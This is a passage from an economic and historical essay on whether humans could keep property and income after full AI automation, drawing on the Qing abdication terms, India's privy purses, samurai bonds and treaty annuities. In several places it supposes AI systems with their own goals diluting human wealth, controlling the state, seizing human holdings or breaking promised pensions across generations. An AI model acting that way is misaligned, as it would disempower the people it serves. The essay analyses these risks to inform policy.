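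| Newcomers take a tenth | 18% | 1% | −3% | 23 years |
| Newcomers take a hundredth | 19.8% | 1% | −1.2% | 58 years |
| Newcomers take nothing | 20% | 1% | −1% | 69 years |
| Owners find better investments than others do | 22% | 1% | +1% | The share grows |

Beren is right that any persistent leak eventually reduces the owners' share to almost nothing, but this could take a few decades or several centuries. Beren guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value in today's economy, but gives no data. If the leak were only 1 percent, owners would lose more of their share through their own spending than through newcomers.

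Fast growth also makes losing the same share of the gains more costly. Losing a tenth of the gains reduces the owners' return by 2 percentage points when wealth grows by 20 percent a year, but by only 0.3 points when it grows by 3 percent. Fast growth would also give owners less time to adjust than Europe's landowners, who had generations to notice what was happening and buy railway shares.

### Why some expect capital owners to take almost everything

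In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that full automation would give capital owners almost all income, as long as property rights hold.

They start from the fact that machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when rich people saved more and built more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. This helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can use the hammers, owners can keep adding both without needing more workers, and capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Wealth then goes increasingly to those who start out rich, save the most and take enough risk to grow their fortunes quickly without going bankrupt.

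Newcomers disrupt this process today because founders and early employees own part of the firms they build. Trammell and Patel expect that to end when "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Beren expects the new entrepreneurs to be AI systems that keep some of what they earn. If humans owned every AI system, the human share of wealth would stay at 100 percent however fast the economy grew. That share could fall if AI systems could own property, even if courts enforced every contract.

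Rudolf Laine made a related argument in an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*. Laine thinks capital will matter more after AI because money will be able to buy talent. At present, rich investors struggle to recognise the best people and persuade them to work for somebody else. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and had a much larger fortune to draw on, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. With AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could run copies of an excellent engineer, so a newcomer with a good idea and no money would have little chance against people who were already rich.

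That would prevent the kind of turnover that ruined the landowners' position, but only if the AI engineers worked for whoever paid them and kept nothing for themselves. One reader of Beren's post wrote that if this had been true in 1800, aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital would have had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Landowners never had servants like that, and they had to compete with industrialists who understood the new economy better than they did. Human owners with loyal AI advisers would not be at such a disadvantage.

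In the formal model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), hardware's share of income rises towards 100 percent. AI software can multiply quickly, but it needs computers and robots, which take longer to build and so become the bottleneck. The model treats income that goes to AI systems that own capital like income that goes to foreigners. If independent AI systems owned 40 percent of a country's hardware, its human residents would therefore be no better off than if a foreign company owned that share. But the model takes ownership as given, so it cannot show whether humans would keep the hardware.

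*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates two of Trammell and Patel's claims: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that only a progressive global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Neither claim implies that the owners of capital will be human. In a comment on the essay, a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* cited Beren and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

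But the two sides disagree less than they seem to about ordinary people's prospects. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no stock in 2022. Among the poorer half, real estate makes up about half of their wealth, and an old house doesn't help build robots. The fastest-growing firms are also increasingly closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Humans could therefore keep all the capital while most people's share of it fell towards zero.

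Which account applies depends on who controls the AI systems. If the systems obey whoever commands them, small human owners lose ground to large ones. If the systems have goals and holdings of their own, they could dilute even the largest human fortunes. In either case, a small owner would have to earn close to the average return and save nearly all of it to keep up. A family that spent its capital would have no wages from which to rebuild it.

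### Would a tiny share be safer?

A small share might at least be less tempting to seize. If humans owned half of all wealth, the other owners could double their holdings by taking it, but they would gain only about 1 percent if humans owned 1 percent. In an economy growing by 20 percent a year, growth would add that much in 18 days, so even a brief conflict might cost more than it brought in. Supporting people generously would also cost the other owners very little.

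But this treats everyone else as a single owner who would share the gains. An AI-run firm that held 0.01 percent of all wealth could become a hundred times richer by taking the 1 percent that humans held. The other owners would lose nothing, so they might not intervene unless they feared being next.

A small share could also be easier to seize, because its owners would have less money to defend themselves and less influence over people who might help them. England's Jews held only a small part of the kingdom's wealth, and this did not protect them from Edward I. In Ming China, the clansmen with the smallest stipends were the least able to get them paid in rice. The small relative gain from seizure protects owners only if their property does not also become easier to take.

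### Growing richer and losing land and energy

Even if nobody attacks their claims, passive owners could become unable to afford what they need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems use scarce resources more efficiently than humans do, markets will tend to move those resources away from human uses. Factories could keep lowering the prices of computers and furniture, but the supply of land on Earth is fixed.

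Suppose a couple whose wealth grows by 17 percent a year, in an economy that grows by 20 percent, spend a fifth of their income on ground rent for their home. If the amount of usable land stays fixed and buyers as a whole keep spending the same share of their income on it, the rent rises by 20 percent a year. It takes two-fifths of the couple's income after 23 years and all of it after about 54, even though their income is by then some 9,000 times what it was. They could move to a smaller plot or a taller building, but this would only postpone the problem.

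People living on returns from AI-run production would not have to pay the rising rent if they owned their land, but any tax on the land's current value would rise just as fast. People who held only shares would be worse off than landowners in this case, whereas during the Industrial Revolution families who kept their fields did worse than shareholders.

This might take a long time to become serious. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that pays for natural resources at about 5 percent, and see few signs of a rise. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the resource share to rise to 100 percent only as robot factories and solar panels fill the world. AI systems might also use deserts, the oceans or space before paying much for suburban land. Beren thinks humans could live much better than now for decades or centuries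 while their share of the economy fell.

Households already compete with data centres for electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion of the later bill to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of the increase through their electricity bills. The extra cost is still a small part of their income, and new power stations could reduce it.

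Food would be harder to give up. The world has about 0.17 hectares of arable land per person. Solar panels on that much land could supply perhaps 17 kilowatts on average, enough for roughly ten of today's AI chips and their cooling. If the chips earned more than the person could pay for food, an owner who wanted the highest return would replace the crops with panels.

People have starved in this way before. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had only slightly less rice than usual, but that wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice. Rural labourers' wages rose a little while rice became several times more expensive. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop instead of wages, suffered less. Critics think Sen underestimated how bad the harvest was, but a real shortage would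 have made a claim on the rice itself even more important. The Ming petitioners asked for rice instead of paper money for the same reason.

A dividend that grew every year would therefore be enough only if it grew as fast as the prices of land, food and energy, or if people also had rights to those things that higher bidders could not take away. Voters could reserve farmland and a basic supply of power for humans, as long as they still controlled the state. If AI systems controlled it, this protection would depend on their leaving land to people who could no longer afford to buy it from them.

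## Pensions and annuities promised to those who gave up power

If AI systems might one day decide whether people keep their land and food, people could try to secure a promise while they still have something to offer in return. Rulers and nations have made similar bargains, giving up power or territory for a promised income.

### Why a promise weakens once power has passed

The two sides agree on a pension while both have power, but most of the payments fall due after one side has given its power up. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose rebels could defeat a king in a war that would cost them 1,000. They offer him 40 a year for ever if he steps down. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those payments are worth 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800, so the rebels save 200 by avoiding the war, and the king keeps his life and an income. Once he has dismissed his army, the rebels no longer have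 a war to avoid. They would save 800 by not paying and lose only some of their reputation, so they will stop paying if that loss is worth, say, 100 to them.

A king who foresees this may fight a war he expects to lose, even though both sides would prefer the deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses similar reasoning to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one instead of trusting its assurances. The king could demand the 800 in advance, but without an army he might not be able to keep it. He could keep some troops, but then the rebels would have reason to fear him. His best hope may be a third party, such as a foreign lender, that the rebels need and that would punish them for defaulting.

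### An emperor and the princes of India

The last emperor of China, six-year-old Puyi, abdicated on 12 February 1912 after four months of revolution. The republicans could probably have won without a deal, but they wanted to avoid a long war. Their terms, reproduced in *The Articles of Favorable Treatment* on the website Exploring Chinese History, gave Puyi 4 million taels of silver a year, later changed to 4 million silver dollars. He also kept his title, his private property and a bodyguard under the command of the republic's War Office.

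*Court and Manchus after 1911*, a chapter of Edward Rhoads's *Manchus and Han*, follows what happened to the republic's promise to pay the Qing court. The republic paid much of the money at first but never all of it, and the court had to keep asking. In 1914 President Yuan Shikai had a clause added to the constitution declaring the terms permanent. He renewed the pledge a year later, when he had decided to become emperor himself and wanted the court's blessing. He died in 1916, and the next parliament left the pledge out of its constitution.

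In July 1917 a general put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days. Even some of the men who had negotiated the terms said that Puyi had forfeited them. Prime Minister Duan Qirui chose to blame the general alone, and the payments continued, though never in full. In 1924 another general, Feng Yuxiang, seized Beijing, and on 5 November his soldiers gave Puyi three hours to leave the palace. Feng cut the allowance to $500,000 a year, and his government apparently never paid any of it.

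Duan objected that foreign governments would no longer trust the republic's word. Such a loss of trust should deter a default, but Feng controlled the city and was willing to accept the loss. Feng's ally Zhang Zuolin reportedly shared Duan's misgivings, but he did not restore the old terms when he took over Beijing himself.

India's princes had a better legal guarantee. When British rule ended in 1947, there were about 554 princely states, whose rulers merged them into India over the next two years. In return, the government promised many of the rulers a tax-free yearly income called a privy purse. The Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993) puts the total at about 58 million rupees a year and notes that each purse could shrink when an heir succeeded. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had led the negotiations, told the constituent assembly in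 1949 that this was a small price for a "bloodless revolution", and that failing to pay would be a breach of faith. The constitution charged the purses to the national treasury, so unlike Alaska's dividend, they did not depend on a yearly vote.

By 1970 about 280 former rulers still received purses, which cost well under 1 percent of the central government's revenue. But some princes had won seats for opposition parties, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to end the payments. A constitutional amendment to abolish them failed in the upper house by one vote in September 1970. The government then had the president withdraw recognition from all the princes, but the Supreme Court overruled him in December. Gandhi won a landslide election in March 1971, and her new majority passed the amendment, which took effect on 28 December.

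The Government of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) justified abolishing the princes' privileges by calling them "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". Tawney had made the same complaint about functionless property. It was true of the privileges because the princes had already kept their side of the bargain by giving up their states. Two of the princes or their heirs later challenged the amendment. In 1993 the Supreme Court of India ruled against them, holding that courts could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one. One judge added that the state could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest.

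### Samurai who received bonds instead of stipends

Japan's new government treated people differently depending on what they could still surrender. In 1869 the feudal lords gave their domains back to the emperor. According to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, each lord could keep a tenth of his domain's revenue. Many lords had been spending less than that on their households, so they often became richer. Their samurai retainers, who had no domains to give up, had lost an average of 44 percent of their hereditary stipends by the time the government abolished the domains in 1871.

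The government created a conscript army in 1873, so it no longer needed samurai as a separate warrior class. It also began offering cash and bonds to those who would give up their stipends voluntarily. Some samurai welcomed the offer. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes how Abei Iwane fought a prefectural governor for the right to surrender his stipend. Abei wrote that anyone who received an unearned income for even one day deprived someone else of a day's labour. But only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

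Like the Ming clan's stipends, the samurai's were a heavy burden, and they still took about a third of government revenue in 1876. On 5 August that year the government made the exchange of stipends for bonds compulsory. A lord with one of the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent interest, which paid 25 percent of his old stipend each year before tax. A samurai with a very small stipend could receive bonds worth fourteen years' income at 7 percent, which paid 98 percent of his old stipend.

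The rates favoured poorer samurai, but they had little income left to protect. Altogether, 313,517 people received bonds with a total value of 174.6 million yen. More than four-fifths of them received 7 percent bonds worth 415 yen on average. These paid 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Several groups of samurai revolted, and the conscript army defeated the largest rebellion in 1877.

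The government had broken its commitment to the samurai as a class, but it honoured the bonds. Basco and Tang (2023), in *The Samurai Bond*, report that it had redeemed all of them by 1906, although inflation soon after the exchange had reduced what the interest could buy. One likely reason the government honoured the bonds is that they quickly became important to people other than samurai. Banks could deposit them with the government as backing for their banknotes, and Nakamura found that banks had deposited 27 percent of the issue. A default would have damaged these banks and the merchants who borrowed from them.

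### Moctezuma's heirs and Native American nations

The descendants of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma II received payments for much longer. Their case least resembles a negotiated handover, since Moctezuma died in 1520 as a prisoner of the Spanish, who took his capital by siege the following year. But the Spanish Crown also wanted a lawful title to Mexico. *Moctezuma's Children* (Chipman 2005) describes how the Crown recognised three of the emperor's heirs as "natural monarchs" with certain inalienable rights. According to the historian Jiménez Abollado, the heirs of Moctezuma's son Pedro asked for money on the grounds of their ancestry, their poverty and the peaceful transfer of their lands to the Crown. Spanish officials could not easily deny that the transfer was peaceful without weakening Spain's own claim.

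Philip II granted the emperor Moctezuma's direct descendants a pension in 1590, and Mexico continued such payments after it became independent in 1821, though it rejected some claims. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a claimant in the 1880s who lost despite collecting documents going back to 1531. According to Miselem's *Money, honour*, the payment to the descendants of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel was worth about $60,000 to $90,000 a year in today's money.

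Mexico stopped paying pensions to Moctezuma's descendants in 1934. The Evening Star's *Montezuma Pensions* (1934) reported that members of Congress wanted to save money and argued that the descendants deserved nothing because Moctezuma had been a coward. Scores of descendants sued and lost. By 1934 the pensions had outlasted Spanish rule by 113 years, even though Mexico did not need a Spanish title to its territory.

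The United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871. Many promised yearly payments, called annuities, in return for land. The nations often signed under heavy pressure, and the treaties did not always protect their remaining land, as the removal of the Cherokee showed.

The United States still pays an annuity that it promised in 1794, when it wanted to keep the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, out of a war in Ohio. The Treaty of Canandaigua promised them $4,500 a year for ever in clothing, animals and tools. The government still sends cloth every year, and the Six Nations value it mainly as proof that the treaty remains in force. The annuity costs the government little, since $4,500 buys only about a twentieth of what it did in 1794. The same treaty promised the Seneca, one of the Six Nations, that their land would remain theirs.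 That promise would have cost more to keep, and the government broke it in the 1960s by flooding about 10,000 acres of Seneca land behind the Kinzua Dam.

Two bands of the Dakota, the Sisseton and the Wahpeton, had a larger annuity that lasted only about a decade. In 1851 they sold their land in Minnesota for $1,665,000. They were to get $305,000 of this for immediate expenses, but much of it went to traders who claimed the Dakota owed them money. The government kept the other $1,360,000 and promised 5 percent interest on it, or $68,000 a year, for fifty years. In the summer of 1862 the payment was late, traders refused to sell food on credit, and some of the Dakota, mostly from two neighbouring bands, went to war. Congress cancelled the annuities of all four bands in February 1863, including those of people who had not fought. Some of the bands recovered part of the money in court in the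 twentieth century.

The government also held money for individuals. From 1887 it divided many reservations into family plots, kept the plots in trust, and leased them to ranchers and to oil and timber companies. It was supposed to pass the income to the owners. Elouise Cobell, who had been treasurer of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 because officials could not say how much they owed about 300,000 people. During the case, Treasury staff destroyed 162 boxes of records. A federal judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties as trustee.

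Cobell and her fellow plaintiffs eventually asked for $47 billion. In 2008 another judge awarded them $455.6 million, but an appeals court overturned the award. They settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the settlement a year later. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, most of whom could expect roughly $1,800. The other $1.9 billion was for buying up plots that had passed to many heirs.

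No one had openly ended these payments, so owners could not tell when the government had broken its promise. They were in the same position as the absentee owners of Jamaican estates, except that their agent was also the state. They won something because a court could demand to see the accounts and was independent of the officials who kept them.

### Comparing the five promises

| Promise | Size | Recipients | Usefulness after the handover | Legal protection | Change of regime | How long it lasted |
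|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moctezuma pensions | About $60,000–90,000 a year in today's money for one line | Scores of claimants by 1934 | Supported Spain's title until 1821 | Royal grant | Survived Mexican independence | 1590–1934 |
| Samurai stipends | About a third of government revenue | 313,517 in 1876 | Little after conscription began in 1873 | Custom and government orders | Survived the shogun's fall, with cuts | 8 years after the shogun's fall, then bonds until 1906 |
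| Qing allowance | $4 million a year, never paid in full | One imperial household | Could bless a new ruler | Agreement, with a constitutional pledge from 1914 | Ended two weeks after a coup | 1912–24 |
| Privy purses | 58 million rupees a year | About 280 princes in 1970 | Little | Constitution | Same regime, after a landslide election | 1950–71 |
| Treaty annuities | $4,500 a year for the Six Nations, $68,000 for two Dakota bands | Whole nations or bands | Little once settlers held the land | Treaties that Congress could override | Same regime | 1794 to today for the Six Nations, 1852–63 for the Dakota |

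The longest-lasting payments were small, but the privy purses also cost little and were still abolished. Their recipients were famous and easy for voters to resent, whereas probably few Mexicans knew about Moctezuma's heirs. There is no clear relationship between the number of recipients and how long the payments lasted.

A constitution can protect a payment only from people who lack the votes or soldiers to change the constitution. Two of the promises had constitutional protection, and they ended after 12 and 21 years. In India, Indira Gandhi had to win an election before she could end the princes' payments, so the princes kept them for another fifteen months.

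Payments could also continue long after recipients had stopped being useful, as in Mexico. Recipients seem to have been more likely to lose their payments when they still had some power. Puyi could be a figurehead for a rebellion, princes could win elections, and some of the Dakota could fight. This gave their opponents a reason to stop paying, and they were too weak to prevent it. The samurai fit this pattern less well, because the government had strong financial reasons to end their stipends before the largest revolt.

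Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. They differ in nearly every other respect, so it is easy to find a difference that seems to explain which promises lasted. They are also among the best-documented cases, so the table would not include a ruler whose successors promised him a pension and killed him soon after.

### A promise from someone who needs nothing

Humans who handed power to AI systems, or to the people who command them, would be in a weaker position than any of these groups. Yuan Shikai wanted Puyi's blessing, and Spain wanted a lawful title. Under full automation, whoever promised the pensions might want nothing that humans could later withhold, so something else would have to ensure that the pensions were paid.

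That support could come from others whom the promisor needed. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi imagines humans as "pure rentiers" and argues that AI systems might respect their property because each system would fear becoming obsolete and losing its own. Filan objects that AI systems could draw a line between those who still do something useful and those who do not. The Indian government drew nearly the same line when it abolished the purses on the grounds that they served no current function. Japan's experience supports Assadi's argument better, but only because the samurai's bonds had become useful to banks and merchants, a protection that a special pension for humans would lack.

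Otherwise, the promisor and every successor would have to want to keep the promise for its own sake. Feng Yuxiang had never agreed to the terms he broke. If AI systems obeyed whoever commanded them, each new commander could break the promise as he did. If the systems had goals of their own, each new generation of them might break it. If every generation had a 99 percent chance of keeping the promise it inherited, and a new one took over every six months, the promise would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting fifty years (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per generation, the chance would be about 90 percent.

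This calculation treats each generation's decision as independent, which may be too pessimistic. Yuan could not choose what Feng would want, but AI systems that cared about a promise might build successors that cared about it too. Humans would have to make sure of this before the handover, while they could still refuse it. They would also need an independent authority to check the payments afterwards, as the court did for Cobell.

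## Fortunes that lasted for centuries

Moctezuma's heirs collected pensions for 344 years, but cases like theirs are well known because they lasted. To learn how long families normally keep their wealth, researchers have to follow a whole population, including the families that lost everything.

### Florentine taxpayers in 1427 and 2011

In 1427 Florence was short of money after long wars with Milan, so it ordered its citizens to declare what they owned. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) uses these declarations, from about 10,000 families, to compare the city's taxpayers with those of 2011. Barone and Mocetti matched people by surname, because nobody has family trees for so many people over six centuries. They checked whether how well off people with a surname were in 1427 predicted the earnings and property of people with the same surname in 2011.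 The comparison covers about 800 surnames and 52,000 modern taxpayers.

The link is weak but real. Modern Florentines whose namesakes were at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5 percent more than those whose namesakes were at the 10th, and their property is worth about 12 percent more. The average taxpayer in the study has property worth about €160,000, so the property gap is roughly €19,000.

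If children inherit about half of their parents' earnings advantage, as studies of modern Italy suggest, only about two-millionths of it should remain after 19 generations (0.5^19). Barone and Mocetti found that about 4 percent remained. But nearly all of the advantage had still gone, and the income from an extra €19,000 of wealth is too little to live on.

Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent. A modern Florentine's grandfather may have moved to the city in the 1950s and happened to have a local name. A surname also follows only one of the more than 500,000 lines of descent that everyone has going back nineteen generations. Barone and Mocetti therefore gave more weight to rare and typically Florentine surnames, and the link became slightly stronger if anything. They also reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 percent of these shuffles produced a link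 as strong as the actual one.

A harder problem is that more than half of the surnames from 1427 do not appear in the modern data. If those families' descendants kept none of their ancestors' advantage, the estimates would fall by half or more but stay above zero.

### Rare surnames in England

Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, collected the wealth at death of 21,618 people with any of 634 surnames that were each held by 40 or fewer people in 1881. In the first generation, people in the richest group of surnames left nearly 190 times as much as a typical person. Four generations later, people with the same surnames left less than four times as much.

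Estimates of how quickly wealth faded depend on the method. Clark and Cummins found that 43 to 50 percent of an advantage passed to the next generation when they compared fathers with their own children, but about 74 percent when they compared whole groups of surnames. After four generations, a 10 percent advantage would shrink to about 0.4 percent if 45 percent of it passed to each new generation, but only to 3 percent if 74 percent did.

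Clark and Cummins explain this by assuming that a person's wealth depends partly on luck and partly on an underlying family status that changes slowly. If a man loses his money at cards, his children may still have a good education and useful friends, which could help them become rich again. Averaging wealth across everyone who shares a surname cancels out much of the luck, so the average reflects family status more closely than one person's wealth does.

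Their most surprising finding is that rich families moved towards the average no faster when estate taxes were much higher. The top rate was 4.1 percent for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and averaged 69 percent for those who died between 1960 and 1993. Some people hid wealth or gave it away before they died. But if Clark and Cummins are right about family status, many families stayed rich partly by becoming rich again. The surname studies therefore cannot show how long property would last under full automation, when no family could rebuild a fortune through a career.

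Other economists read the 74 percent figure differently. Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, point out that parents pass on skills, money and a place to live, among other things, and that some of these fade faster than others. Surname groups give most weight to whatever fades slowest. The higher figure may therefore be a better guide to the distant future than the father-to-child figure, but it is not a corrected version of it. Santavirta and Stuhler (2024), in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, add that results from names depend on how much the samples of parents and children draw on the same families.

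*Multigenerational Transmission of Wealth* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using actual family links. It traces Florentine households through four tax records between 1403 and 1480. The correlation between a father's rank in the wealth distribution and his son's was just under 0.5, which would imply about 0.24 between grandfathers and grandsons. The actual figure was 0.44. The sample included only 223 grandsons, but the result supports the view that family advantages fade more slowly than a comparison of parents and children suggests.

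### The Grosvenor estate

A few families did much better than average. In 1677 Sir Thomas Grosvenor, a baronet from Cheshire, married twelve-year-old Mary Davies, who had inherited about 500 acres of mostly marsh and pasture west of London. The city grew over her land, which became Mayfair, Belgravia and Pimlico. Her descendant, the seventh Duke of Westminster, heads a family with a fortune of nearly £10 billion.

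The Grosvenors left most of the construction to other people. They let plots on ground leases, often for 99 years. Suppose a builder leased a plot for 99 years at a fixed £10 a year and spent £1,000 on a house. When the lease ended, the family would own the house as well as the plot, and could let the two together for perhaps £300 a year.

Ground leases also limited what landlords lost if they underestimated how much their land would be worth to newcomers. A landlord who leased a field too cheaply lost money only until the lease ended, rather than permanently, as in a sale. The Grosvenors, for example, did not have to guess in 1725 what Mayfair would be worth a century later.

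The first Earl Grosvenor ran up huge debts, largely through horse racing, and trustees took over his income, but a family settlement protected the London land. Professional agents and surveyors negotiated the leases and checked the builders' work. Trustees now own most of the family's assets, which a property company manages.

Taxes did more damage to the fortune than the earl did. The second duke died in 1953, and his estate owed about £18 million in death duties, which took eleven years to pay. The family also sold Pimlico in the early 1950s. When the fourth duke died of cancer in 1967, his executors persuaded a court that a war wound from 1944 had contributed to his death, which made his estate exempt.

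Trusts have since reduced the burden. Britain taxes most large estates at 40 percent when the owner dies, but it taxes many trusts at up to 6 percent every ten years. At the top rate, this takes about 17 percent over thirty years (1 − 0.94³). Trustees also know when the tax is due and can save for it.

The Grosvenor family could not prevent Parliament from changing the terms of its leases. From 1967 many people with long leases on houses could force their landlord to sell them the freehold, sometimes for the price of the site alone. Supporters argued that leaseholders had already paid for the building, much as Locke's followers distinguished a house from the land under it. After leaseholders had bought about eighty houses in Belgravia, the family's trustees complained to the European Court of Human Rights. They lost in 1986, when the court held that a government pursuing social justice could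 pay owners less than the full market value. This was a mild form of expropriation, and it cost the family only a small part of its fortune.

### A Dutch bond from 1648

In 1648 a Dutch water board called Lekdijk Bovendams borrowed 1,000 guilders for work on the river Lek and promised to pay 5 percent interest forever to whoever held the bond. Yale University bought the bond for about €24,000 in 2003. In 2015 Yale collected twelve years of interest, a total of €136.20, from the board's successor.

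Nobody has ever had a good reason to cancel this debt. Doing so would save the board €11.35 a year, probably less than the cost of the paperwork. The board gets its money from local people whose land would flood without it, so every government, including the French and German occupiers, has wanted the board to keep working. The board also needed lenders to trust it, because a flood could force it to borrow at any time.

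Dutch people who had lent to their national government did worse. In 1810 Napoleon cut the interest on the Dutch national debt by two-thirds, because the state could not afford to pay it in full. Interest on the water board's debt might also have been cut if that debt had been larger.

The bond still pays interest, but the payments have lost most of their value. In 1648 the interest was 50 guilders a year, about two months' wages for a labourer. The rate has since fallen to 2.5 percent and prices have risen enormously, so a year's interest is now less than an hour's pay at the Dutch minimum wage.

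### How many fortunes would survive by luck

Some fortunes would last for centuries even if no family did anything special, so the Grosvenors may have kept theirs by luck. If 1,000 rich families each had a 1 percent chance of losing their fortune every year, about 49 would still be rich after 300 years (1,000 × 0.99^300).

A historian who studied the 49 might find that all of them had family trusts and good managers. That wouldn't show that either helped if the other 951 had also had them. If only half of the original families had trusts, we would expect about 25 of the survivors to have them by chance. Finding 45 would then be good evidence that trusts helped, or at least that they were correlated with something else that did. Most great English estates were under family settlements, including many that their owners lost, so the Grosvenors' settlement explains little by itself. The same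 problem applies to the water board's bond, because only a handful of the board's old bonds still exist, and the ones that owners mislaid or cashed in don't get written about.

The calculation also assumes that each family's luck is independent of the others'. In the past this was partly true, since one heir's gambling did not ruin other families. Under full automation, millions of people might depend on the same AI managers and electronic register of shares. In the extreme case, all 1,000 families would keep or lose their fortunes together, with a 5 percent chance that all of them were still rich after 300 years and a 95 percent chance that none were.

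### What the survivors had in common

The Grosvenor estate and the water board bond have some things in common. An organisation that could outlive any individual kept the records for each. People continued to need the land in central London and the flood protection that backed these claims. Neither country had a revolution that abolished private property.

Other fortunes had some of these advantages and were still lost. English monasteries could also outlive their members, but Henry VIII took their land in the 1530s. Before the First World War, the city of Moscow issued bonds to pay for waterworks, sewers and trams. Muscovites still needed water after 1917, but the Bolsheviks stopped paying the bondholders. The second Duke of Buckingham lived under the same laws as the Grosvenors, but he spent so much that his creditors forced a sale of the contents of his house at Stowe in 1848.

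The absence of a revolution against property comes closest to being necessary for fortunes to last, since no private landlord in Russia still owned an estate after 1918. But saying that fortunes last where nobody abolishes them nearly restates the result, and it doesn't explain why some places never had such a revolution.

The Moscow bonds were small but numerous, and the government could cancel them all with one decision. A dividend for every human being would have the same weakness. One person's payment might matter as little as Yale's €11.35, but the total could be large enough to give someone a reason to cancel it.

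### Whether the surviving owners were passive

The Grosvenors were active owners. They acquired the London estate through a marriage, and family members represented Chester in Parliament for most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They went to court over taxes and leases. In 1993 the sixth duke left the Conservative Party in protest at a law that extended leaseholders' rights. The family also moved part of its wealth abroad, so it no longer depends entirely on two districts of London.

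Rich Florentines behaved similarly. Belloc and colleagues found that sons were more likely to keep their family's place in the wealth distribution if both their father and grandfather had held political office, or if their family had long belonged to the city's main marriage network. This evidence is only suggestive, because wealth also helps people win office and marry well.

Landowners as a class relied on newcomers too. Jones describes in *Landed Estates and Rural Inequality in English History* how individual families rose and fell while the system of great estates survived. Merchants and manufacturers kept buying land with money they had made elsewhere, including fortunes from Lancashire cotton. The people who ran the country were often landowners and saw no need to abolish the system. Many of the owners who kept it going had therefore been active in business or politics, or their parents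 had.

The holders of the 1648 bond were much closer to true rentiers, because they only had to keep a piece of goatskin safe and ask for the interest. Their claim is also the one that lost almost all of its value.

### What owners could still do under full automation

Some of these activities would still be open to people living on returns from AI-run production. They could marry, but a marriage between two shareholders would only combine what humans already own. They could stand for office, but this would protect their income only if elected humans still commanded the AI systems. They could also sue and lobby. Excellent AI lawyers might be cheap, but the other side would have them too, and the owners would still need a court willing to rule in their favour.

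Owners would find it harder to change assets well, because they would have to rely on AI advisers. People would no longer make new fortunes in trade or industry to replace the ones that families lost.

Owners need little knowledge to adopt two useful habits, spending less than they receive and leasing scarce assets instead of selling them. If they leased land to AI-run firms for 30 years, they would then get back the land and any buildings on it, even if they had no idea what the firms had done there. The firms might remove their machines and let the buildings decay in the last few years, but the owners would still have the land, whatever it was then worth.

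This would work only if the enforcers made the firms leave when their leases ended. It would also fail if the firms got the law changed before then, as British leaseholders did in 1967.

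## Whether AI systems would have their own reasons to respect human property

A landowner who leases a field to an AI-run firm needs some way to make the firm leave when the lease ends. Developers might train AI systems to obey property law, but whoever controls the training could change that. Human owners would be safer if AI systems also had selfish reasons to respect their property. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would have such reasons if they owned property themselves.

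Under this proposal, AI systems with consistent goals could refuse work, earn wages, and own land, shares and bonds. Humans could no longer own the AI systems, but they could still own land and companies, including the companies that build AI. Assadi, who works for a firm that sells training tasks to AI developers, told Filan that AI systems will probably come to own most property whatever humans do. The argument that they would leave the rest alone has four steps:

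1. Property is a convention that every owner relies on. People respect one another's houses partly because they expect everyone else to.
2. If somebody seizes one group's property, other owners fear that they will be next. They work and invest less, so there is less for anyone to buy.
3. AI systems that owned property would share this fear, especially if they expected newer systems to make them obsolete.
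4. They would therefore spare humans who live purely as rentiers, even if they could easily defeat them.

On Assadi's view, large societies protect property because it helps strangers cooperate, and AI systems would need that help too. They would not have to like people or have a human instinct for property to respect what people own. Assadi doubts that humans have such an instinct. Among many hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter has to share the kill, and one who refuses may face ridicule, exile or even death.

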